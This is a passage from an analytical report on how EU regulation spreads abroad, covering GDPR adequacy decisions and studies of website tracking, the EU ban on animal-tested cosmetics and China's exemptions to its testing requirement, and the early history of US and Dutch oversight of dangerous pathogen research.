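Under the GDPR, a company based in the EU owes the same duties to its users everywhere. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook made an American company, rather than its European subsidiary, the provider for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Frankenreiter reports that some commentators thought the main aim was to remove the risk of European enforcement over those users. A company can't avoid EU rules for European consumers by moving elsewhere, which is why Bradford calls them an inelastic target, but it can move its contracts with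 other users to a company outside the EU.

### The control over transfers

Suppose a French retailer wants a call centre in São Paulo to handle complaints. The call centre needs customers' names, addresses and order histories, and the GDPR restricts sending them to Brazil. The retailer can send the records freely if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that Brazil protects personal data well enough. Without one, the retailer must ensure that suitable safeguards and rights are in place, and it faces higher costs and a greater risk of liability, as Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, an early version of their study.

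A call centre in a country with an adequacy decision is then cheaper to hire than the one in São Paulo. The São Paulo company can't obtain a decision for itself, but the Brazilian government can seek one by bringing the country's law up to the European standard. The US health department has not recognised any country's rules for research on people, so foreign governments can't gain a similar benefit by matching US rules.

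### How Brazil obtained its adequacy decision

Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law in 2018 and later set up an independent authority to enforce it. The law became fully enforceable in 2021. Legislators discussed the GDPR as a model when they considered the first draft, according to a map of privacy laws by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

In September 2025 the Commission opened the formal procedure. It sent a draft decision to the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, which approved it and noted that the Brazilian rules closely matched the GDPR. On 26 and 27 January 2026 the Commission and Brazil adopted decisions recognising each other's protections (Kanstinger 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

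The Commission had to find that Brazil's protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which leaves room for differences. Brazil has its own rules on fines, reporting data breaches and the legal grounds for using data. Businesses, public bodies and researchers can now send data in both directions without extra safeguards. The European decision excludes transfers made only for policing or public security. Each side will monitor the other and hold a first review within four years, and may suspend or repeal its decision if the other's protection falls short.

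Brazil waited more than seven years after passing its law for the decisions, so its legislators could not have counted on a quick reward. The decisions came less than two weeks after the EU signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Brazil, so data protection may have been part of a wider effort to bring the two economies closer.

### Counting the laws

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Since then an average of 3.3 countries a year have passed one, and since 2020 the average has been 5.4.

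At that rate, about 27 countries adopted a law between 2020 and early 2025, so roughly 145 of the 172 had one before 2020. Those earlier years averaged about three new countries a year. The faster growth since then is weak evidence for an effect of the GDPR, because the averages divide at 2020, two years after the GDPR took effect, which puts Brazil's law in the earlier period. A long-run average also hides any acceleration that began before the GDPR.

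The number of countries with data privacy laws doesn't measure how much those laws changed, either. A country that had a weak law in 2005 and rewrote it along European lines in 2020 adds nothing to the total. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) counted 12 new countries in 2023 and 2024 and concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws.

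### Older laws and other causes

Many countries passed privacy laws long before the GDPR, including Israel in 1981, Australia in 1988, Canada and Argentina in 2000, and Japan in 2003. The GDPR cannot have caused these laws, but Europe may still have influenced some of them. Turkey modelled its 2016 law on the EU's 1995 directive, and the EU was issuing adequacy decisions before the GDPR, including one for Argentina in 2003. Israel's law is harder to attribute to the EU because it came 14 years before the directive.

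Revisions made after 2018 are better evidence of the GDPR's own influence. In 2020 South Korea amended its 2011 law and brought its data protection authorities together in one commission, and CEPA credits this amendment with earning the country its adequacy decision. Switzerland rewrote its 1992 law the same year in response to the GDPR and kept its adequacy status. Both countries had adequacy status to gain or lose, and both changed their laws in the direction the European Commission wanted.

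The pressure seems weaker once a country has an adequacy decision. Argentina still relies on its 2000 law, which does not require companies to assess the risks of their data processing, and several attempts at reform have failed. Canada's law is also old, and a bill meant partly to protect its adequacy decision has not passed. Withdrawing a decision would disrupt European companies as well as foreign ones, so the Commission has reason to be patient.

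Some neighbours of the EU have a stronger motive than data transfers for adopting similar laws, because they want to join and members must apply EU law. Albania's law of December 2024 expressly aligns with the GDPR, and Georgia replaced its data protection law in 2022 while seeking to become a candidate for membership. These laws are evidence of European influence, but not of what the EU can achieve by controlling data transfers.

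Other governments borrowed selectively from the GDPR. India's 2023 law gives people rights over their data and requires consent, but it leaves out some central GDPR principles and gives the government broad exemptions. China's 2021 law resembles the GDPR but is less detailed, and analysts say it is intended to protect national security as well as individuals. These choices fit Crum's account of regulators who watch each other and adopt what suits them.

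Countries may also have adopted similar laws because they were reacting to the same scandal. In March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of Facebook users. Regulators in Australia and Canada later took action against Facebook under their own older laws.

The United States is the clearest case of a country resisting the pressure over data transfers. It has no general national privacy law, so the Commission approved special arrangements for American companies. European judges struck down two of them, Safe Harbor and, in 2020, Privacy Shield. Congress still did not pass a general law, although American companies had a great deal to lose. The states were more active. By August 2019 more than half had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces to consider them (Chander, Kaminski and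 McGeveran, 2019, *Catalyzing Privacy Law*). California passed its law in 2018 but did not adopt the EU's main rule on tracking, which requires companies to ask people before sharing their data for advertising. California lets companies share the data until a person objects.

### Copied laws without enforcement

Some countries have copied the text of the GDPR without creating the regulator it depends on. CEPA reports that Egypt's 2020 law gives people detailed rights but that the country had no regulator to enforce them. Indonesia's 2022 law resembles the GDPR in structure, but its supervisory body did not yet exist in mid-2025. Zambia's 2021 law provides for neither fines nor an independent regulator. Uganda has a regulator, but critics say unclear penalties have undermined it.

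Unenforced data protection laws may still be useful, because a court or a later government can build on them and lawyers may advise companies to comply in case enforcement begins. But a person in Lusaka whose data a company misuses gains little from a right that nobody enforces. Such a statute is limited evidence that the rules have spread, much like the Federalwide Assurance, which records a hospital's promise to follow American research rules but not whether the hospital keeps it.

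A copied law works better in Switzerland, partly through online generators that let small businesses produce a privacy policy by filling in a template from a few answers. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) reports that 18% of local Swiss websites explicitly used a generator, and that using one was associated with compliance up to 15 percentage points higher. Careful businesses may be more likely to use a generator, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

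### What 110,000 websites did in 2018

Adoption of a law abroad and changes in company practice need separate evidence. Peukert and colleagues looked for changes in practice among websites that the GDPR does not cover, using a public archive that records how websites load. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, with 21 snapshots before the GDPR took effect and 12 after.

When someone opens a news site, the browser usually also loads content from other companies' servers, such as an advertisement or a script that counts visitors. Each request reveals at least the visitor's internet address, and the server may reply with a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the browser later. The researchers counted the outside domains each page contacted and how many of them sent cookies. They then estimated how far both numbers fell immediately after the GDPR took effect,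 allowing for the earlier trend.

| Website and audience | Outside domains contacted | Domains sending cookies |
|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU website, audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign website, EU audience | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign website, audience elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR does not apply to the websites in the last row, which made up 62% of the sample. They still cut their outside connections, so the rule seems to have spread in practice. The cuts were largest where both the website and its audience were in the EU, which also fits the law. However, the websites in the last row contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a 2.2% cut is about a third of one domain.

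The change was also brief. Connections overall soon resumed their upward trend, and by November 2018 the websites not covered by the GDPR contacted more outside domains than before it took effect. Their use of cookies had returned to its old level by about October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies.

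The study had no comparison group, since the GDPR could in principle affect any website in the world. The researchers checked whether the Cambridge Analytica scandal could explain the drop. Connections to Facebook's servers declined in most groups after the revelations, but they fell much more when the GDPR took effect. The last row of the table is open to more doubt, because the researchers judged a website's audience by its domain name, its language and its traffic rankings in EU countries. A site with a modest European readership could end up in the wrong group, and some owners of such sites may have acted because they thought the GDPR might apply to them.

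Almost all of the reduction came from less popular websites, with little sign of one among the 1,000 most visited. This is evidence against treating Google and Facebook as typical, and it makes studies of large companies' privacy policies hard to compare with this one.

### One privacy policy, unequal rights

Frankenreiter studied what 693 websites promised in their privacy policies. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and run from outside the EU, and 336 served Germany or the United Kingdom. In the two weeks around the GDPR's start date, sites in the US group replaced or added almost 20% of their policy text on average. But only 66 of the 357 changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook did, and 133 added nothing between April and July 2018.

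The revised policies promised more, on average, to Europeans than to Americans. For 150 of the American websites, coders compared the policies of April and October 2018 with nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased, and scored each policy separately for what it promised Europeans and what it promised Americans. In October the average score was 2.98 for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Of the 150 websites, 52 met a majority of the requirements for Europeans, and only 10 did so for Americans.

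Companies treated European users differently from others in several ways. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites on 22 May 2018 but did not change the American one. Pinterest used a single policy but offered its list of rights only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). In April 2018 Airbnb let any user ask it to erase their data, but by January 2019 its policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

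*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems to contradict this. It compared the privacy policies that 177 companies showed to Americans and Europeans before and after the GDPR took effect. It found that 75% of the companies used the same policy for both groups, and concluded that EU law had spilled over into the United States.

Both results can be right, because they measure different things. A company with a policy like Pinterest's shows everyone the same text, so it counts toward the 75%, but that text gives Europeans rights that Americans lack. In Frankenreiter's sample, 58 of the 150 websites favoured Europeans and the other 92 did not. Those 92 make up 61% of the sample, which is not far below 75%, but many of them promised little to anyone, so their equal treatment of users is not evidence that the GDPR has spread. Among the websites that did strengthen their protections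 in 2018, most reserved at least some of the improvement for Europeans.

The studies also used different samples, with Frankenreiter choosing heavily visited websites and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis choosing companies from a range of markets. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview, Davis says that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR and that compliance is imperfect even in the EU. The two studies therefore agree that few Americans receive the full protection of European law.

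The two studies disagree about why some companies treat everyone alike. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that companies were more likely to extend the protections that were cheap to provide, and they consider their results consistent with companies wanting to avoid the cost of running two standards. Frankenreiter looked at the 70 American websites that had improved their protections and found evidence against that explanation. Larger websites were more likely to use a single standard. If the cost of separate systems were the reason, small websites should have been more likely to do so, since they have fewer users over whom to spread it. A website's share of European visitors made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to extend the new rights to everyone, probably because their users care a lot about privacy.

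Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the best predictor of European protections in a company's American privacy policy was whether it had an office in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff in Europe persuade their American colleagues to take the rules seriously. They found no support for the idea that companies acted for fear of being fined if a European came under the American policy. An EU office may also be a sign of a large company with a reputation to protect, so the influence of European staff is hard to separate from concern for reputation.

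A policy can also promise more than the company delivers. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was on automatically for many American users, according to a US government complaint in a case that Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion. Frankenreiter still considers policies a fairly good guide to practice, because a company that breaks its own policy risks legal action. But researchers cannot see most of what companies do with data.

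### Ten countries, the same websites

Tracking is easier to observe than the use of stored data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* measured it using servers in ten cities, including Berlin, Madrid, São Paulo, Seoul and Los Angeles, so that websites would treat each server as a local visitor. In January 2025, the researchers opened the same 525 globally popular websites from every city. They monitored each page for 60 seconds without clicking anything and counted its connections to companies on a list of known trackers. For every country except the United States, they also visited 525 locally popular websites.

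Of the 525 global websites, 420 loaded properly in all ten countries. They averaged 4.2 tracker connections for a visitor in Germany and 5.3 in Spain, compared with 11.2 in Australia and 11.7 in California. The average across the two EU countries was 4.8, which is 50.5% lower than the average of 9.7 across the other eight. Since the websites were the same, their owners must have treated visitors differently by location, or used advertising companies that did.

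The researchers also checked screenshots for cookie banners, and found that the websites followed a few distinct strategies.

| Where the website showed a banner | Websites | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| Exactly three countries | 40 | 10% |
| Exactly two countries | 72 | 17% |
| No country | 97 | 23% |
| Any other number | 92 | 22% |

Of the 72 websites that showed a banner in exactly two countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. These companies had clearly separated European visitors from everyone else. The 119 websites with a banner everywhere are the study's main evidence for a Brussels effect, but they overstate how much protection has spread. The researchers counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, even if it offered no choice. All ten countries also generally require some form of notice, so part of the 28% could reflect local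 law.

The same cookie banner can have different effects in different places. On a sample of 36 websites, researchers found that ignoring the banner rather than accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California, where websites may track people until they opt out. They conclude that European law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in the EU.

Websites can now easily buy software that separates visitors by location. Almost a quarter of the visits to the 420 websites involved a connection to a geolocation server run by OneTrust, which provides consent-banner software. This may help explain the different result of an early test by Peukert and colleagues, which found that connections on 775 websites fell after the GDPR by 16.7% for users in the EU and 16.6% for users in the United States. But that test had only one month of pre-GDPR data, and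 it measured the change in tracking, whereas the later study measured its level.

The websites responded much less to laws that resemble the GDPR. Brazil, South Korea and India also require consent before tracking. Yet of the 40 websites that showed banners in exactly three places, ten showed them in Germany, Spain and Brazil, and five in Germany, Spain and South Korea. Sixteen showed them in Germany, Spain and California, which has a laxer rule but has brought cases against companies such as Disney and Sephora.

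Local websites in Brazil made more tracker connections on average than those in Canada, where the law lets companies track people until they object. Brazil's regulator has so far mostly punished failings such as poor responses to data breaches. EU regulators, by contrast, had issued 833 fines totaling about €3 billion by March 2026 to companies that used data without a valid legal ground.

In South Korea, about 76% of local websites connected to at least one tracker but only 1.8% showed a consent banner, which suggests that many ignored the consent rule. However, they made few tracker connections on average, about as many as local websites in Spain, and the list of trackers may miss some Korean companies. South Korea has an adequacy decision, so the Commission's approval of a country's law does not guarantee that websites there ask for consent.

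The researchers found a correlation and stress that they cannot prove the laws caused the differences. Advertisers may pay more to reach Americans and Australians, which would attract more trackers whatever the law. Servers in a data centre may not receive the same pages as ordinary users, and the study could not detect data that a website passes on from its own servers. Still, advertising prices alone do not easily explain the 68 websites that showed banners only in Germany and Spain.

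### The EU's plans to loosen the GDPR

The EU is considering changes to the rules that other countries copied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would narrow the definition of personal data to information whose holder can identify the person, according to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). A laboratory that received coded patient records without the key might then fall outside the GDPR.

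The member states resisted, and by May 2026 their draft had dropped three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The position they agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition and would reduce the number of cookie banners. It would also let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many AI companies already rely on this ground, but lawyers dispute whether they may, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes the result as weaker data protection.

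None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. It is too early to see any effect on the countries that copied the GDPR, but the existing rules give some idea of what could happen.

Loosening the GDPR would not by itself change the laws other countries modelled on it. Brazil's 2018 law would stay as it is until Brazil's Congress amended it, and could end up stricter than the GDPR in some respects. Countries seeking an adequacy decision might get one more easily, because the Commission compares their protection with the EU's own. Governments under pressure from business could also cite the European changes as a reason to relax their laws.

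Brazil's January 2026 decision covers the EU's level of protection, so Brazil could also suspend free data transfers to Europe if it judged that the EU had weakened its rules too far. That would be a drastic step against a large trading partner, and the October position seems too modest to prompt it.

If EU law no longer required banners, global websites could respond faster than governments. A company that shows a banner only in Germany and Spain would probably remove it. The 119 websites that show banners everywhere might remove them everywhere, unless local regulators objected.

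The EU is also borrowing from the United States. California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon recognise a signal that browsers can send automatically to tell every website that the user opts out of tracking. The Commission's proposal moves towards such signals, which could replace many consent banners, but the member states' October position puts no obligation on browsers.

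## The European ban on animal-tested cosmetics: market access against a conflicting rule

The EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics protects laboratory animals, whereas the GDPR protects people in Europe, whose location a website can usually detect. A shopper in Paris can't tell whether a laboratory in Shanghai tested a face cream on rabbits, and EU inspectors have no authority there, but the EU can keep the cream out of European shops. For years, however, China required the rabbit test before it would let the same cream in.

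### From a testing ban to a sales ban

In EU law, cosmetics include soap, shampoo and toothpaste as well as make-up. No authority approves them before sale, so each manufacturer has to assess whether its ingredients could, for example, irritate the skin or cause cancer. Manufacturers often relied on animal tests for this.

European legislators first adopted a sales ban in 1993, to start in 1998. They acted on ethical grounds, before any non-animal method had passed formal validation. After two postponements, a 2003 law set the present dates, which the European Commission lists on its website.

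| Start date | What the EU banned |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2004 | Testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU |
| 11 March 2009 | Testing cosmetic ingredients on animals in the EU |
| 11 March 2009 | Selling cosmetics newly tested on animals for simpler effects, such as skin irritation |
| 11 March 2013 | Selling cosmetics newly tested on animals for complex effects, such as cancer and harm to reproduction |

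A testing ban applies only to laboratories inside the EU, so companies can send their tests elsewhere. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013) reported that about 90% of cosmetics testing already took place outside the EU in 2008. Laboratories in the EU used 8,988 animals for cosmetics in 2004 and 344 in 2009, but the assessment estimated that companies still used at least 15,000 a year abroad for EU purposes.

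The sales ban covers every cosmetic on the EU market, including imports, so a Korean manufacturer with no laboratory in Europe has to comply to sell there. In 2000 the Commission proposed replacing the sales ban with a testing ban, partly because a sales ban is harder to enforce. The European Parliament and the member states insisted on both.

### Relying on an animal test

*Regulation (EC) No 1223/2009* (2009), the EU's cosmetics law, bars products tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". It was unclear whether that covered a test done to satisfy Chinese requirements. In *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013), the European Commission took the view that a company breaks the ban only if it relies on the animal data in its European safety assessment. The company must still record the Chinese test in the file it keeps for inspectors.

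Three companies had ingredients tested on animals outside the EU so that they could sell cosmetics in China and Japan, and they also wanted to sell in Britain, then an EU member. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which decided in September 2016 that a country may ban such a product if the results are used to prove its safety for the EU market, according to the CJEU's *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016). The law firm Bristows' *Cosmetics welcome on the EU market* (2016) points out that a product can still be sold if its maker does not rely on those results, although some news reports described the ruling as a ban without exceptions.

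Companies may also use animal data from before the deadlines, and the Commission accepts later data from tests that another law clearly required, such as the rules on medicines or food. These exceptions cover many ingredients, because about 90% of cosmetic ingredients have other uses. The European Commission calculated that a large company added about 80 ingredients a year to its range, and about eight of them were new to every industry. The ban mainly blocks those eight. In the worst case, it would also block 21 to 36 of the other 72, because data from other industries might be missing or unsuitable.

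National authorities enforce the ban through spot checks of companies' files. In 2013 the Commission knew of no product that these authorities had withdrawn because of the 2009 sales ban. Companies may have complied, the exceptions may have left few ways to violate the ban, or authorities may have made too few checks to find violations.

### Selling in both Europe and China

China's requirement was an exception to Bradford's pattern, in which meeting the strictest standard is enough to sell everywhere. A company that refused to test on animals met the European standard but failed the Chinese one. In 2010 the EU had almost half of the world's cosmetics sales, so few large companies would have given up Europe for China. Chinese authorities evidently saw the conflict as a problem, because they supported postponing the 2013 deadline when the Commission consulted other governments about it.

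Companies could still obey both laws. Suppose a French firm makes a lipstick from ingredients that have been in use for decades. It uses old data to prove the lipstick's safety in Europe. A Chinese laboratory then tests the finished lipstick on rabbits, and the firm notes the result in its European file without relying on it. The firm sells the same lipstick in both markets but relies on different safety evidence in each.

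That solution fails for a new ingredient whose safety only an animal test can show. The impact assessment forecast that some companies would develop separate products for export, but that only a few of the larger ones could afford to. About 76% of the large companies that answered an industry survey expected the development and production of innovative products to move outside the EU to serve emerging markets. These were forecasts by an industry that wanted the deadline postponed.

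Customers made the choice harder than the law did. Many shoppers and certification schemes treat a brand as "cruelty-free" only if nobody tests its products on animals anywhere, even on a government's orders. The French make-up brand NARS angered many of those shoppers when it decided in 2017 to sell in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *China moves towards ending testing of cosmetics on animals*. The testing requirement kept cruelty-free companies, including the singer Rihanna's Fenty Beauty, from importing directly into China, according to Dazed.

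Brands that refused the tests could still sell online from abroad to Chinese customers, because the requirement did not cover those orders. Until May 2021, they could not sell in duty-free shops on the Chinese island of Hainan, which were allowed to sell only animal-tested cosmetics, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Breakthrough for Hainan duty free cosmetics sales*.

### China's exemptions

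China has relaxed its requirement in three main steps. It classes products such as shampoo, lipstick and perfume as "ordinary" cosmetics, and products such as hair dye, sunscreen and skin whiteners as "special" cosmetics.

| Year | Products newly exempt | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ordinary cosmetics made in China | Non-animal tests accepted in the EU, or existing safety data on the ingredients |
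| 2021 | Imported ordinary cosmetics | A government certificate for the factory's quality system, and a sufficient safety assessment |
| 2026 | Perms, some hair dyes, whiteners that only cover the skin, and ordinary cosmetics with new ingredients | Same as in 2021 |

China's first step in phasing out animal tests for cosmetics, which VegNews' *China to Phase Out Cosmetics Testing on Animals* (2013) reported in advance, kept the testing requirement for imports. A foreign company could avoid the test by making its shampoo in China, but not by shipping it there.

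Article 33 of the Chinese regulator's rules on registration documents (NMPA, *化妆品注册备案资料管理规定*, 2021) extended the exemption to imports from 1 May 2021. The article excluded products for children, products with new ingredients still under safety monitoring, and companies the regulator had singled out for closer supervision. If several factories make a product, each needs a certificate.

A company cannot issue that certificate to itself, so its access to the exemption depends on its government, much as a Brazilian call centre depends on Brazil's adequacy decision. The Chinese condition changed what European governments did. France's medicines agency opened an online platform for certificates in January 2021, according to Nexreg's *China to Waive Animal Testing for Imported General Use Cosmetics*. The consultancy Exponent (2021) reported that Britain and Germany could also issue them but the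 United States could not. Canada had no comprehensive national system either, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Practical guide for Canadian cosmetic products*.

The exemption let some brands enter the Chinese market without animal tests. Cruelty-Free Kitty, a consumer website, lists Dove, Herbal Essences and Supergoop! as cruelty-free brands sold in China. But certification schemes can be stricter than the law. According to the consultancy Cisema's *China Expands Animal Testing Data Exemptions* (2026), meeting China's conditions does not automatically satisfy them.

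The third step took effect on 29 July 2026. It covers non-oxidative hair dyes but still excludes ordinary cosmetics for children, according to ChemRadar's *China NMPA Releases Eight Major Matters Concerning Cosmetic Registration and Filing* (2026). It also leaves out sunscreens, hair-loss products and oxidative hair dyes. China has made animal tests avoidable for most products but has not banned them.

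### Why China relaxed its rules

One explanation is pressure from abroad. In March 2013 the Commission said it would raise non-animal testing with China, and China announced its first exemption within the year. *Animal-testing no longer mandatory in China for imported general-use cosmetics*, by the animal welfare group ACTAsia, credits the 2021 change to years of work with China by the British government, the EU, companies and campaigners. But European exporters would have wanted imports exempted first, and they waited seven years longer than producers in China.

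Better tests are a second explanation, and they clearly made the change easier. The EU's deadlines pushed companies and governments to pay for alternatives. Between 2003 and 2009, 13 new methods passed validation, compared with six between 1998 and 2002. One uses laboratory-grown human skin to check whether a substance is an irritant. A cosmetics company that developed such skin now sells it to others. Alternatives can also be much cheaper and faster. One partial replacement for the animal test of whether a substance causes cancer costs €12,000 to €35,000 per substance and takes two to seven weeks, while the animal test costs at least €1 million and takes three years.

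Non-animal test methods spread through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for chemical tests. Regulators in many countries accept results obtained under those guidelines, so a method that Europe paid to develop can replace an animal test in a country with no ban. Under its 2014 exemption from mandatory animal testing, China accepted methods approved in the EU.

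Science only partly explains the details of these rules. A shampoo made in Canada is no riskier than the same shampoo made in France, yet in 2021 only the French one could readily qualify for China's exemption from animal testing. The EU also acted without alternatives for every animal test, and the Commission acknowledged in 2013 that full replacement was impossible and in some respects "not even close". The EU chose to go without some new ingredients, while China kept requiring animal tests where it thought the evidence insufficient.

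The interests of domestic industry best fit the order of events. China exempted its own factories first, and the 2021 exemption was part of a wider effort to make cosmetics easier to launch. According to Shen's *People's Daily* report, *2025年我国化妆品市场规模超万亿元* (2026), China had approved only 14 new cosmetic ingredients in more than three decades before 2021, and the number has since grown rapidly. Domestic brands took 57.4% of Chinese cosmetics sales in 2025, and exports reached $7.82 billion.

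According to a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, the regulator's reasons for the 2026 changes included lower research costs, the international principle of replacing animal tests where possible, and help for Chinese brands expanding abroad. A Chinese company that wants to sell a new product in Europe needs evidence that doesn't rely on animal tests, and an exemption at home lets it use the same evidence in both markets. Market access probably influenced China through its own exporters as well as through European diplomats.

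That influence may weaken as China's cosmetics market grows. The Chinese market passed 1.1 trillion yuan, well over €100 billion, in 2025, while the EU market was worth €71.8 billion in 2010. The figures come from different years and methods, but Europe can no longer count on having a much larger market than China.

### Bans in other countries

Britain banned testing cosmetics on animals in 1998, before the EU did, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Cosmetic testing*. The EU ban therefore partly extended a member state's rule. In March 2013 the Commission reported that Israel and India were considering the EU's example. Israel's sales ban took effect that year, and India banned testing and imports in 2014. New Zealand (2015), South Korea (2017), Taiwan (2019), Australia (2020), Mexico (2021), Canada (2023) and Brazil (2025) later passed or brought in bans.

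Laws against animal-tested cosmetics outside the EU differ in scope. New Zealand bans testing within the country but does not restrict imports. South Korea allows an animal test if a company's export market requires one, which spared Korean exporters a conflict with China's rules. Canada's law is closer to the EU's because whether a product can be sold depends on whether the seller relies on new animal data to establish its safety.

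The dates are consistent with European influence, and Canada's choice of the same trigger is a stronger sign of borrowing. However, the same campaigners worked in many of these places. Humane Society International's worldwide #BeCrueltyFree campaign could have produced similar laws in several countries without any legislature copying the EU. The new tests also made a ban easier for every country that came later. Market access is the least convincing explanation for New Zealand's ban, since a ban on testing at home does not help a company sell in Europe.

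There is still no common international rule. In 2018 the European Parliament called for a worldwide ban by 2023 on testing cosmetics on animals and on trade in cosmetics tested that way, but no such ban was in place by then.

The effect on animals is also uncertain. The Commission estimated that companies used 15,000 to 27,000 animals each year outside the EU, and it expected the 2013 ban to spare only some of them. Humane Society International estimated that China's tests on imported ordinary cosmetics alone used 50,000 to more than 120,000 rabbits a year over the decade before 2021. If these estimates are roughly right, China's exemption could spare more animals than the sales ban did directly.

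### Animal tests under EU chemicals law

The ban also conflicts with REACH, the EU's chemical safety regulation, which requires companies to show that a substance is safe for the workers who handle it and allows animal tests as a last resort. In August 2020 the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, required the German company Symrise to run animal tests on two sun-blocking ingredients, homosalate and 2-ethylhexyl salicylate. According to Premium Beauty News, manufacturers use both only in sunscreens.

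Symrise went to court with support from animal welfare groups, Unilever and the ingredient makers' federation. It lost in November 2023, when the EU General Court upheld the agency's demand (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2023). The argument for such tests, quoted in CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023), is that workers need protection whatever the substance is used for. A factory worker may breathe in far more of a powder than a sunbather absorbs from the finished cream, so a consumer safety assessment may not show whether the substance is safe for workers.

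After the judgment, a company still cannot order a new animal test to prove that its cream is safe for customers, so campaigners went too far in calling the ban "virtually meaningless". But the judgment undercuts what most shoppers probably think the ban promises, that nobody in Europe will test a new cosmetic ingredient on animals. The European Parliament had said in July 2020 that testing under REACH must not compromise the ban, according to Humane Society International's *European Chemicals Agency ruling undercuts historic cosmetic animal testing ban*. In 2026 the EU adopted a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessments, as Humane World for Animals' *EU roadmap on safety testing reinforces shift towards animal-free science* reports. Until regulators accept other evidence of worker safety, REACH can still require the tests.

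## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research: rules that mostly stayed at home

The EU can keep a face cream out of European shops, but research on a dangerous virus seldom leads directly to a product. It usually ends in a scientific paper, while the virus stays in a laboratory freezer. A government that objects to how a foreign laboratory did the work therefore has no product to block at the border.

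Some virologists alter pathogens to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Health officials could then watch for those changes in nature and prepare vaccines. But an altered virus could escape accidentally, and someone could use the published findings to do harm. American policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or security. The term "gain-of-function" covers any change that gives an organism new or stronger properties, so it includes much harmless biology.

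Ordinary research ethics offers little help with dangerous pathogen research. Ethics committees protect the people who enrol in a study, who can refuse to take part, but an outbreak could reach people in any country who were never asked to accept the risk.

### Two influenza papers

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had a draft paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The papers described versions that did spread between laboratory animals, one made by a team in Rotterdam and the other by a team in Wisconsin. The US health department, HHS, had funded both teams.

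American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, to review the drafts. The board had no legal power over the drafts. It first recommended publishing them without certain details that could help someone misuse the work, but changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that members voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of the other.

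The Dutch government did have legal power over the Rotterdam paper. EU law requires a licence to export certain sensitive goods and technology, and the government decided that sending the paper to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export. Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, applied under protest and received a licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence. Export licensing lets a government control which papers leave its country, but not what laboratories elsewhere do, and refusing a licence would leave the altered virus in the laboratory.

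In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. It covered one virus and bound only those who signed, but unlike every American rule that followed, it did not depend on who funded the research.

### The American rules from 2012 to 2024

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research in March 2012. Agencies had to look closely at proposals that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful. They then weighed the risks against the benefits. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, called this step probably the most complicated part of the policy and noted that it had received little attention.

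In 2013 HHS added a stricter framework for H5N1 research. Projects had to meet seven conditions and be approved by officials above the funding agency. Epstein considers the first condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under it, researchers should not build a pathogen unless something like it could arise in nature. Otherwise, the laboratory would be creating the only danger that its research could help to prevent.

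Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 led to the next restriction. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they should have inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. In October the White House paused funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, although none of the accidents had involved enhanced viruses.

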